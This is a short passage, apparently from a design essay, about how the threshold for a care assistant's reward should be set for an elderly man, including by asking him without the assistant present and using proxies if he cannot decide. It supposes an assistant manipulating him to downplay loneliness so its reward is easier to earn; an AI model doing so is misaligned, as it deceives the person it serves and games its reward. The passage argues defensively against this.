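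While he can decide, somebody should ask him for the figures when the assistant is not there and has not prepared him for the question. The assistant should have no influence over his answers, because persuading him that a lonely day does not matter much would lower the threshold and make its reward easier to earn. If he can no longer decide, the designer can use wishes he recorded earlier, or ask whoever has legal authority to act for him, within minimum standards set by a regulator.
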